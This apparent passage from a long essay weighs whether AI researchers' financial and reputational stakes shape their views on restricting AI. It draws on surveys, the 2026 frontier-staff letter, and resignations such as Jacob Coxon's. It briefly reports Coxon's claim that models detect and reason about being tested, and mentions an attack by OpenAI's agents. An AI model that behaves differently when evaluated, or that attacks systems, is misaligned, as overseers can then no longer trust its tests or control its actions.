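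The benefits of AI could be very large, and people could die if a delay held back a cure. But a temporary restriction postpones most benefits without cancelling them. Suppose AGI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, unless a catastrophe destroyed them all at the start. A two-year pause would lose 4 per cent of those benefits. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about four percentage points, or by less if we also count the people the catastrophe would kill. A researcher who makes this comparison and honestly expects a smaller reduction has a sound reason to oppose a pause.

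A researcher who only ever adds up the benefits of her work is probably rationalising. Bengio writes that benefits are not enough when the possible outcomes include disasters on a par with nuclear war. His earlier reasoning contained a different mistake. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI well before it reached human level, but those gains would be a reason not to restrict weaker systems and wouldn't support building stronger ones.

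The claim that rivals would not stop is harder to check, because it depends on what other companies and governments would do if someone offered them an agreement. But people can believe that the race will continue without joining it. Bengio thinks it very unlikely that anyone will halt the growth of AI's capabilities, and he blames money and competition between companies and between countries, yet he concludes that researchers should work on AI that has no goals of its own.

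A company has a sound reason to keep developing AI if a less careful rival is close behind and no agreement could bind that rival. This reason weakens as the company's lead grows. It also supports a restriction that covers everyone, as the argument about replacement does. A researcher who says that rivals would not stop, and then opposes international talks or ways to check compliance, is probably rationalising, unless she can explain why an agreement would fail or do harm. The frontier employees who signed the July 2026 letter passed this test, since they kept their jobs but asked for the tools an agreement would need.

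Researchers who rely on several of these reasons should check that the reasons are consistent. For example, an engineer may believe both that someone else would do her job just as well and that her presence at the frontier matters for safety. These beliefs are consistent only if people who care about safety are much scarcer than people who can do the job.

### The stake in having warned

A researcher who starts warning about AI acquires a new stake. Moore and colleagues point out that people tend to bring their beliefs into line with positions they have already taken, to avoid seeing themselves as hypocrites. People also remember the arguments they have made more easily than the arguments against. Someone who has told newspapers and legislators that AI could destroy humanity would find it embarrassing to take that back, and might lose grants, invitations and friends by doing so.

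Bengio has a lot to lose if he changes his mind about the risks of AI. He has testified before the US Senate, led an international report on AI safety and said he will devote the rest of his life to reducing the risks. His main technical proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The proposal would matter less if AI agents turned out to be easy to control. These interests could make it harder for him to return to the view he held before 2023. They can't explain why he gave up that view, since he acquired most of them by doing so.

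In his 2023 essay, Bengio asks people on both sides who have taken strong positions, "including myself of course!", to explore the emotions behind their certainty. He objects both to confident predictions of doom and to ridicule of the danger as science fiction. The lawsuit experiments suggest that being aware of a bias does little to remove it. Mentioning a weakness in his own argument probably helps more. He notes that several researchers, himself included, have argued that systems like today's lack something that deliberate reasoning requires.

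His critics can also check his forecast of 5 to 20 years by 2043. His warning of catastrophe will be harder to test, because if no catastrophe happens, people who warned of one can say that the precautions worked.

In the valuation experiments, opposite biases nearly cancelled out. The average private valuation across buyers' and sellers' agents was $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the experts' $14 million. But the experimenters had put equal numbers of people on each side, whereas many more people earn a living from building AI than from warning about it. If the two groups are equally biased in opposite directions, a simple average of AI researchers' opinions will understate the danger.

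## Whether AI researchers' views follow their stakes

If stakes bias AI researchers as they biased the agents in the valuation experiments, surveys should show that, among people who know the same amount about AI, those with more to lose from a restriction support it less. An engineer with unvested shares in OpenAI should be less supportive of a pause than a professor with the same knowledge and no shares. The gap should also depend on who would lose from the restriction. The professor might support a cap on the largest training runs but object to a rule that delayed his own papers.

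The large surveys of AI researchers only loosely test the prediction that views follow stakes. Their closest measure of a researcher's stake is whether the person works in industry or at a university. Most of the questions are about danger, and someone can think AI is dangerous and still oppose restricting it.

### The surveys and their questions

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the long-term risks of AI, has run similar surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 but did not publish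 until September 2026.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports the answers to their question about speed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

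| Survey | Carried out | Answers | Response rate | Reported question closest to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 | 17% | Institutions should review the ethics of risky work before publishing it: 59% agreed |
| Grace and colleagues, first round | June–Aug 2022 | 738 | 17% | Society should give AI safety research more priority: 68% agreed |
| Grace and colleagues, second round | Oct 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Best speed for AI progress: 35% slower, 27% unchanged, 39% faster |
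| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible": 29% agreed, about 40% disagreed |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Dec 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | None reported |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | Oct 2026 | 103 | Not reported | Slow the most advanced development: nearly 40% in favour |

The 7.6 per cent for the London survey includes everyone who started it. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3 per cent of those invited.

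Researchers are divided on how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the concern that rivals would race ahead. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower", while 16 per cent chose "much faster". The Cybernews poll is more recent, but it had only 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be more than nine percentage points even if the sample were random. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This may be the Cybernews poll, with the "slow" and "stop" responses combined.

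The surveys asked different questions about danger, so their results can differ without contradicting one another. AI Impacts asks what probability people put on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in December 2024, when the mean was 18.3 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

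The people who run these surveys have their own views on AI. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they note focuses on existential risk, treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, helped pay for the AI Impacts surveys and for Zhang's. But O'Donovan's team wants policymakers to attend to present harms and stop speculating about future ones, and its headline result suits that view. The percentages are best read after checking how each question was worded.

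### University and industry researchers compared

The most detailed comparison by workplace, by Zhang and colleagues, gives little support to the idea that researchers' views follow their stakes. They asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. On a scale from 0 to 3, industry researchers rated safe and aligned AI 2.38 on average, and academics rated it 2.36. After the team controlled for factors such as gender and country, workplace did not significantly predict how important researchers thought the issues were, how much they trusted various institutions, or how much priority they wanted safety research to have.

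Some of the results don't fit the idea that researchers' views follow their stakes. Industry researchers trusted OpenAI less than academics did to act in the public interest (1.21 against 1.55 out of 3), though only 19 industry researchers rated it. They were also more opposed to researchers building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, which is work that companies can sell. The averages on openness fit the idea better, since academics were keener than industry researchers on sharing trained models, which are often a company's most valuable property. This was the largest gap among the seven things the team asked about, but the team found no significant difference between the two groups on sharing.

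The question closest to a restriction was about reviewing the ethics of risky work before publication, and Zhang and colleagues did not break down the answers by workplace. The survey is also out of date. In 2019, few people owned shares in an AI company that could make them rich, so a restriction would have threatened much less personal wealth.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more inclined to think the public too anxious about AI, which fits well with the thesis that views follow stakes. Their other comparisons fit it less well. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. Nobody in a firm named environmental damage as their main worry, against 2 per cent in universities, which might reflect an interest. But people in firms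 more often named hype (7 per cent against 4) and job losses (9 against 7), both of which reflect badly on their own industry.

One of the paper's survey questions was whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text and images, a rule that would cost companies money. Of the academics, 47 per cent said yes, as did 43 per cent of the industry researchers, a difference too small to be statistically significant. This is some evidence against the thesis that researchers' views follow their stakes, because a permission rule would be expensive for frontier developers, though it would cost most other firms very little. On the broader question of whether to develop AI as quickly as possible, the paper splits the answers by belief in AGI but not by employer.

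Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task, and of how that would turn out, varied with personal characteristics, including work in industry. Most characteristics made no significant difference. The exceptions they describe are gender and where people took their first degree. Seniority also had little effect on how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was, although senior researchers have more of a reputation to protect. These forecasts don't directly measure support for restrictions. Portfolio reports no comparison by employer for the December 2024 round.

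### The missing frontier staff

These surveys include few of the people with the largest stakes. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among the respondents. The AI Impacts team thinks its latest round probably under-represents frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. In the London survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

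"Industry" includes people who adapt models for insurance companies as well as frontier staff. If, hypothetically, support for a restriction were 30 points lower among frontier staff than among all other researchers, and frontier staff made up a tenth of industry respondents, average support in industry would be only three points lower than in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues had roughly 980 respondents outside universities and research organisations and 3,280 inside, so on a question that split people evenly, they could not have distinguished a gap of less than about 3.6 points from chance. They could therefore have missed a very large effect of stakes among frontier staff.

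University researchers also have stakes, as Abdalla and Abdalla showed by counting professors with company ties. Comparing researchers by workplace therefore contrasts people with large stakes and people with smaller ones, which would further shrink any difference in views.

### What the July 2026 letter adds

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* provides evidence about the people the surveys miss. All 1,171 signatories in the early count worked for frontier AI companies, and many presumably own shares. The letter shows that people can support restrictions despite having a stake in AI development.

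The statement is weaker evidence against the thesis than it seems from that number, because the signatories asked the US government only to support developing tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to use them. An employee who expected a pause to cost her half her savings could sign and still oppose the pause later.

We also don't know whether the signatories were typical. The 1,171 signatories came from several companies, and Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September 2026. If all of the signatories had worked there, they would have made up about 22 per cent of its staff, so their share of the companies' combined workforce must be well below that. The share among researchers could be higher, because the 5,300 include people in sales, law and accounts. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, distrusted the US government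 or wanted something stronger.

Signing probably carried little risk for most people. An employer can always pass over a critic without giving a reason, but some of the companies' own leaders signed too, so a junior engineer working under them was agreeing with the boss. Investors were not visibly frightened either, since Anthropic went public less than four months later at about $1.5 trillion. Nobody can tell from this letter whether frontier staff support a binding pause as often as equally well-informed people with nothing to lose. If they do, that would be strong evidence against the thesis that researchers' views follow their stakes.

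Signatures are also a poor guide to why people sign. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed signatories of the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, and found that many had signed for reasons other than the risk of extinction. This fits the worries people described to O'Donovan and colleagues. Someone who fears misinformation, or dislikes the concentration of power in a few companies, has reason to want a pause whatever they think about extinction. So a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction does not determine whether she will support a restriction, and anyone studying stakes has to ask researchers about the restriction itself.

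### Other explanations for a gap

If a better survey found that frontier staff were less willing to support restrictions, their stakes might be the reason, but the same gap could appear even if stakes had no effect on anyone's views.

People who think AI is dangerous may refuse to work at the companies that build it. In another invented case, half of 1,000 new researchers support a pause. One in ten of the supporters takes a job at a frontier developer, compared with one in five of the rest. The developers then employ 50 supporters and 100 others, so support among their staff is 33 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Departures have the same effect. Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned on 8 September 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).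 When someone with his views leaves, the average level of worry among employees falls slightly, even if the views of those who remain are unchanged.

Selection can also make frontier staff more worried. People who expect powerful AI soon have a good reason to join the companies most likely to build it, whether they want to get rich, make it safe or take part in building it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or control of AI as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent of those who did not). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If developers attract such people, their staff could be both unusually worried about AI and unusually keen to develop it quickly. If worried people join but their stakes make them less willing to support restrictions, the two effects could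 cancel out, and a survey would show no gap between frontier staff and other researchers.

Researchers' views may also reflect what they know. Staff at frontier AI companies use models that outsiders have not seen, and may be right to be calmer or more alarmed as a result. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls this "ridiculously high". His minimum is the same as the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, so in this one case a researcher with inside knowledge and a job at an AI company does not give a lower estimate than outsiders do.

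O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support an older idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. But they report comparisons by employer, gender and opinion, and an academic who studies language models may be closer to the technology than many people in firms.

People can work on AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field's 2025 survey of why experts disagree about existential risk found that the least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues similarly found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Learning the arguments may have worried them, or they may have studied the arguments because they were already worried. Either way, readers of a survey that ignores this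 knowledge could mistake unfamiliarity for bias.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A useful study would start before people had stakes. Researchers could survey several thousand doctoral students before they looked for jobs, then again one year and three years after they started work. If the students who went to frontier developers already opposed restrictions more than their classmates did, selection would explain that part of the gap in views. If their views diverged only after they started work, the job must have changed them, through what they stood to lose, what they learned or whom they worked with.

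To separate the effects of stakes and knowledge, the study needs people who see what employees see but have no financial stake in the company. The embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed would come close if someone other than the company paid them. If employees and evaluators changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts, knowledge would be the likelier cause. If only the employees turned against restrictions, that would suggest their stakes had influenced them. The study should compare changes in view rather than the views themselves, because people who volunteer to be evaluators are probably more worried than average to begin with.

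Share grants offer another test. When investors sharply raise a company's valuation, someone who joined the month before may gain far more than someone who joined the month after, although both do the same work and know the same things. If stakes affect views, the earlier group should be less willing to support a pause. Reliably detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 400 people in each group. Anthropic grew by a little over 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so each group would cover about two months' hiring if everyone answered. At the 15 per cent response rate that Grace and colleagues achieved, each would cover more than a year's hiring, and the groups would then differ in much besides their shares. The study would need a company's help to get a high response rate, and a guarantee that the company would never see individual answers. It would also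 compare people with large stakes to people with larger ones, so it could miss an effect that comes from having any stake at all.

The questions should describe definite rules, such as a two-year ban on training models above a stated size. Researchers could randomly assign respondents to be told that the ban would cover only their own employer, only a rival, or everyone. The version covering everyone matters most, because an employee can reasonably object to a rule that holds back her company and lets a less careful one overtake it. If she opposes a ban on everyone but supported the same ban as a student, a short test of her knowledge of safety research and a question about which evidence changed her mind would help show whether she has learned something since then or only gained a personal stake.

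## Warnings that cost the speaker something

Until someone runs such a study, outsiders mostly have to judge warnings one speaker at a time. They can't see what a speaker believes, but they can often find out how the warning hurts the speaker's own interests. A *statement against interest* is a claim that harms the person who makes it, such as a call for a pause from an engineer whose shares would lose value if one happened. Many people find such a claim more convincing than the same claim from someone with nothing at stake, and American courts have a rule based on the same idea.

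### The rule in American courts

US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof that what was said is true. A witness in court takes an oath, knows the occasion is serious, speaks in front of the jury and has to answer the other side's questions. According to teaching material from Lewis & Clark Law School, these safeguards are generally missing when people speak elsewhere, but some kinds of statement are less likely to mislead, including those against the speaker's interest.

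Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes a hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest. The speaker must be unavailable as a witness, and the statement must have been so contrary to their financial or property interests when they made it, or so likely to expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person in their position would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, corroborating circumstances must also support a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution, according to *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019). An amendment of December 2024 deals with how judges should assess that corroboration, according to notes by the North Dakota Courts, which have since changed their own rule to match.

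In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest. A man whom police had caught with cocaine admitted his own part, said the drugs belonged to Williamson, and then refused to testify. The court held that judges must decide separately whether each remark goes against the speaker's interest. Admitting to a crime doesn't make the rest of a confession trustworthy, and blaming someone else may even help the person confessing.

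When a researcher resigns and publishes a long warning, readers should judge each claim in it separately. The researcher may have given up a lot by resigning, but some of the claims may have required no sacrifice, or may make the researcher look good.

The legal rule works best for facts that the speaker is in a position to know. A shopkeeper who sincerely tells a friend that he owes a supplier $5,000 is almost certainly right, but an AI researcher who sincerely predicts a catastrophe can still be wrong.

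### How much a costly warning should change an estimate

Statisticians call the fraction in the formula for evidential credibility the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is the chance of a warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of a warning if it is not.

In this invented example, a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system is dangerous (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). One expert is neutral. The other has a lot to lose by warning, so she warns less often, whether or not the system is dangerous.

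| | Neutral expert | Expert with much to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 10 |
| Listener's estimate after a warning | 43% | 71% |
| Listener's estimate after silence | 11% | 15% |

A warning from the neutral expert raises the odds to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent. A warning from the expert with much to lose raises them to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, or 71 per cent.

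An expert's silence is also evidence. The neutral expert has a 0.4 probability of staying silent if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, so his silence halves the odds and lowers the estimate to 11 per cent. The expert with a stake would probably say nothing in either case (0.7 against 0.97), so her silence lowers it only to 15 per cent. A listener who gives extra weight to warnings from people with a stake should therefore also give less weight to their silence.

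A stake doesn't always make a warning stronger evidence. If the second expert's stake had halved both of the neutral expert's chances, to 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio would still be 3. Her warning is stronger evidence because her stake deters her from false warnings much more than from true ones. This is plausible if many false warnings come from people who want attention or haven't thought very hard, since they will usually give up once speaking is against their interests. It is less plausible if the people who give false warnings sincerely believe them.

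Suppose that half of the neutral expert's false warnings are insincere and half are honest mistakes, so each kind has a chance of 0.1. If giving a warning meant a large personal loss, that might eliminate the insincere warnings and halve the sincere ones, true or false. The ratio would then be 0.3 to 0.05, or 6, and the listener's estimate after a warning would be 60 per cent. A larger loss would deter honest experts equally whether they were right or wrong, so it would raise the ratio further only if it made them check their reasoning before they spoke, which people with a lot to lose may well do.

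### Experiments on persuasion

Psychologists have tested whether audiences are more persuaded by people who argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview with a criminal who argued either for stronger courts or for more lenient ones. Other readers got the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he asked for leniency, which would have helped him. When he asked for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

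Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Beforehand, they told participants something about his background or his audience that led them to expect him to side with either the environment or business. He was more persuasive, and seemed less biased, when the speech contradicted what they expected.

The researchers distinguished between two biases that listeners may suspect. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a one-sided view because of his background, whereas one with a *reporting bias* knows better but tells the audience what it wants to hear. A personal sacrifice is good evidence against a reporting bias but much weaker evidence against a knowledge bias. A researcher who has spent years among colleagues who expect AI to be catastrophic could give up a fortune to repeat what they all believe.

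David Combs and Peggy Keller (2010) found that people considered politicians more trustworthy when they acted against their own interests. But politicians need trust to win elections, so one who appears to sacrifice something may gain more than he loses.

These experiments measure how credible a speaker seems. The criminal and the politician were characters in a text, so participants could not check whether they were right, and neither had actually given anything up. The results make it likely that audiences will believe a researcher who seems to have given something up to speak out, but whether they should depends partly on what the researcher really gave up.

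### Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, after about a decade there. He told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He also wrote on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without worrying about the effect on the company.

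He gave up a salary, but probably not much else of financial value. He was in his mid-seventies and had told interviewers that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might have retired soon anyway. There were no reports that he had forfeited any shares.

Geoffrey Hinton probably sacrificed more by expressing regret about his work than by resigning from Google. Scientists seldom say that the work they are famous for may have been a mistake, and he had no obvious reason to say so unless he believed it. Even so, he may have lost little, since he won a Nobel Prize the following year for his early research on neural networks.

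His resignation also suggests that some people who stayed may have kept quiet despite sharing his fears. If one of Google's most eminent researchers felt he had to leave before he could speak freely, a junior engineer there with a mortgage might well say nothing.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it got closer to AGI. The next month, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Employees who refused could lose shares that had already vested, and the agreement barred those who signed from telling anyone it existed.

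Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose his shares, which made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by them. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares or hold them to the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Under the legal test, his refusal still counts in full, because only the speaker's interest at the time of the statement matters. He was also giving up something he already owned, which is harder for most people than passing up a future gain.

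But his risking his savings for the freedom to criticise OpenAI is not evidence for any particular criticism. It does show that he seriously expected to have something to say. He later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. The scenario should get no extra credit for that risk, but it dates its predictions, so readers can compare them with what happens.

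The agreements also made other people's silence misleading. Suppose ten former employees say nothing about danger, and a listener treats each one like the expert with much to lose in the example above. If they all decided independently, their silence would reduce the listener's estimated chance of danger from 20 per cent to just under 1 per cent. If all ten had signed an agreement like OpenAI's, they would have been silent whether or not there was a danger, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. Because the agreements were secret, listeners could not know to make this correction.

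### Jacob Coxon's two sets of shares

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving, presumably with vested shares.

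Coxon has not said how large his grant was. Most of it would have paid him for work he had not yet done, so the best measure of his sacrifice is the part that would have vested if he had waited another two months. He would then have owned those shares shortly before Anthropic went public, and could still have published the same warning. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he said the financial cost had barely affected his decision.

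However, Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. On 9 November 2026, he spoke at Stanford with the political philosopher Rob Reich (Stanford HAI, *Regulation, Policy, Governance*). NDTV quotes an exchange in which Reich pressed him on whether the shares undermined his credibility.

Coxon replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." Reich said Coxon could take the moral high ground. Coxon accepted that he could, and that his arguments might be easier to make without the shares. He said he would donate the money if he thought this "would change anything". Reich suggested it would give him more moral credibility. Coxon agreed, but said Reich could also stop asking the question. When Reich called that a dodge, Coxon said, "Yeah."

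The exchange made Coxon look bad, but it does little to weaken his warning as evidence. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that he wants governments to limit training to 5 per cent of AI computing power, with an international body monitoring chips to enforce the limit. This would severely restrict OpenAI and probably reduce the value of his shares. If he sold them first, he could call for the same limit at no cost to himself. Giving them away would be a costly sign of sincerity and might well persuade more people, but he would then have less to lose from the limit.

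His resignation thread does not seem to protect OpenAI or promote it at Anthropic's expense, which makes the shares less of a problem. In the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he writes that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understand them well but are racing to get there first. He calls both companies irresponsible.

Coxon's warning may even have cost him money as a shareholder. A few days after Coxon resigned, Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* leaves open whether Coxon's thread contributed to this or whether OpenAI would have waited anyway. A delay hurts shareholders who want to sell, but outsiders can't tell how much it affected Coxon, because he hasn't disclosed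 how many shares he has.

Former employees may also be unable to sell their shares when they want to. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, says he is "just stuck" with $700,000 of its shares, which he considers overvalued (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). Calling them overvalued in public went against his financial interest, because a buyer who believed him would pay him less.

### Coxon's claims, remark by remark

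Coxon's claims did not all hurt him equally. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but was worried it would do so in future. He told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more influence by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. These remarks weaken his position as a critic who resigned on principle, so they are probably sincere. His doubts were about resigning, though, and he did not say he had become less worried about AI.

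In his thread he also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who speak carefully to the press are more frightened in private. The second claim is hearsay, and he had little to lose by making it after he resigned.

Other researchers did support his account of what people in the industry believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that he and his colleagues really believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent if there is no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that concern tends to increase with seniority, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez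 regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*.

Their statements are good evidence that the fear is real, at least among researchers who work on safety, but weaker evidence that it is justified, since people who work together and read the same papers can make the same mistakes. Speaking up probably did them little harm. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", and within days its chief executive was calling for a slower pace himself.

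Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* makes the most useful criticism of Coxon, which is that he released no documents and pointed to no specific method of attack or actual harm. Listeners therefore have to rely on his judgment to decide whether he is right. One of his claims was more specific, and embedded evaluators could check it. He said that models now know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that researchers see this every day.

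### One resignation among thousands

Listeners who hear about a researcher's resignation seldom think about the researchers who stayed. Suppose that 100 people are like the expert with much to lose, and that each decides independently. Even with no danger, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one would give a warning, so a single warning from the group would be weak evidence. The number of warnings would be far more informative, since the listener should expect about 30 if the danger were real and about three if it were not.

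Anthropic had thousands of employees when Coxon resigned, so it would not be surprising if one left in alarm whether or not AI was dangerous. But the small number of resignations doesn't show that AI is safe. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than giving the warnings in the example, and frightened employees may stay because they think they can do more good inside, as Coxon now suspects. To interpret the number of resignations, we would need to know how often researchers resign over dangers that turn out to be imaginary, and nobody has a good record of that.

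The same reasoning applies to people who give reassurance. A safety researcher whose grants depend on public concern speaks against her own interest if she announces that the danger is smaller than she thought, so she deserves the same extra credit as an engineer who warns. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, does not get that credit for calling the fears "made up". His company sells the chips that AI companies use, so he would have good commercial reasons to say this whether or not it was true.

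### What people gain by leaving

People who leave can also gain from it, and listeners should weigh those gains against what they gave up. Within two days, Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views, by Mills's count, and Coxon gave interviews to Axios, *Wired* and CBS News. Two months later he drew about 200 people to the event at Stanford, where he said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". A young researcher who wanted to be famous might think that much attention was worth giving up a few months' unvested shares.

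Coxon probably did not resign to get attention, because most resignation posts get little and he could not have counted on his doing better. But the next person to resign will know that his did. If dramatic exits become a reliable way to get attention, more people will resign that way without being convinced of the danger, and each resignation will be weaker evidence than his was.

Leaving can also lead to a new career. Kokotajlo now runs an organisation that forecasts the development of AI, and other former employees can look for work at safety charities. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says that a further $40 billion a year for the funder depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. A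 researcher who gave up her shares to join such a charity would have a professional interest in public alarm about AI, but a restriction that reduced those companies' valuations could also reduce the money available to pay her.

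## Calls for restriction that would benefit the caller

A researcher who gives up shares to warn about AI is easier to believe than an executive whose company might profit from the rules he asks for. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* two months before Anthropic listed its shares, and within days critics accused him of asking the government to protect his company from competitors. Economists have described several ways a company can gain from a rule on its own industry, even when obeying the rule costs it money.

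### How a company can gain from a rule

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit. George Stigler set out the idea in his 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation for themselves (quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). A few companies each stand to gain a lot from a rule and lobby hard for it, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to fight it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. An AI regulator might be easy to capture, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

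A company can also gain from a rule without influencing the regulator. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by *raising rivals' costs*, even if its own costs go up too. Suppose a rule requires every AI company to spend $50 million a year on audits, and a small company with annual sales of $300 million and a profit of $30 million closes as a result. If half its sales go to a large competitor that keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, the competitor earns another $60 million before paying for its audits, so it gains $10 million overall. If it gets only a third of those sales, it earns another $40 million, and the rule leaves it $10 million worse off.

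Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", also from 1983, describes restrictions supported both by people who think they are right and by people who profit from them. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the ban because it closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban. The two groups didn't have to work together, and the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether drinking was harmful. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the phrase to AI and counts Anthropic among the bootleggers.

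An agreement to slow down could work like a cartel. A frontier model loses value as soon as a rival releases a better one, so companies that agree on a slower pace have longer to earn back what they spent. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) compares this to the Phoebus cartel of 1924, in which Osram, Philips and General Electric claimed to be standardising light bulbs and agreed that a bulb should last 1,000 hours.

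A company may also ask for a mild rule to avoid a severe one. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* makes a similar point about state laws like California's.

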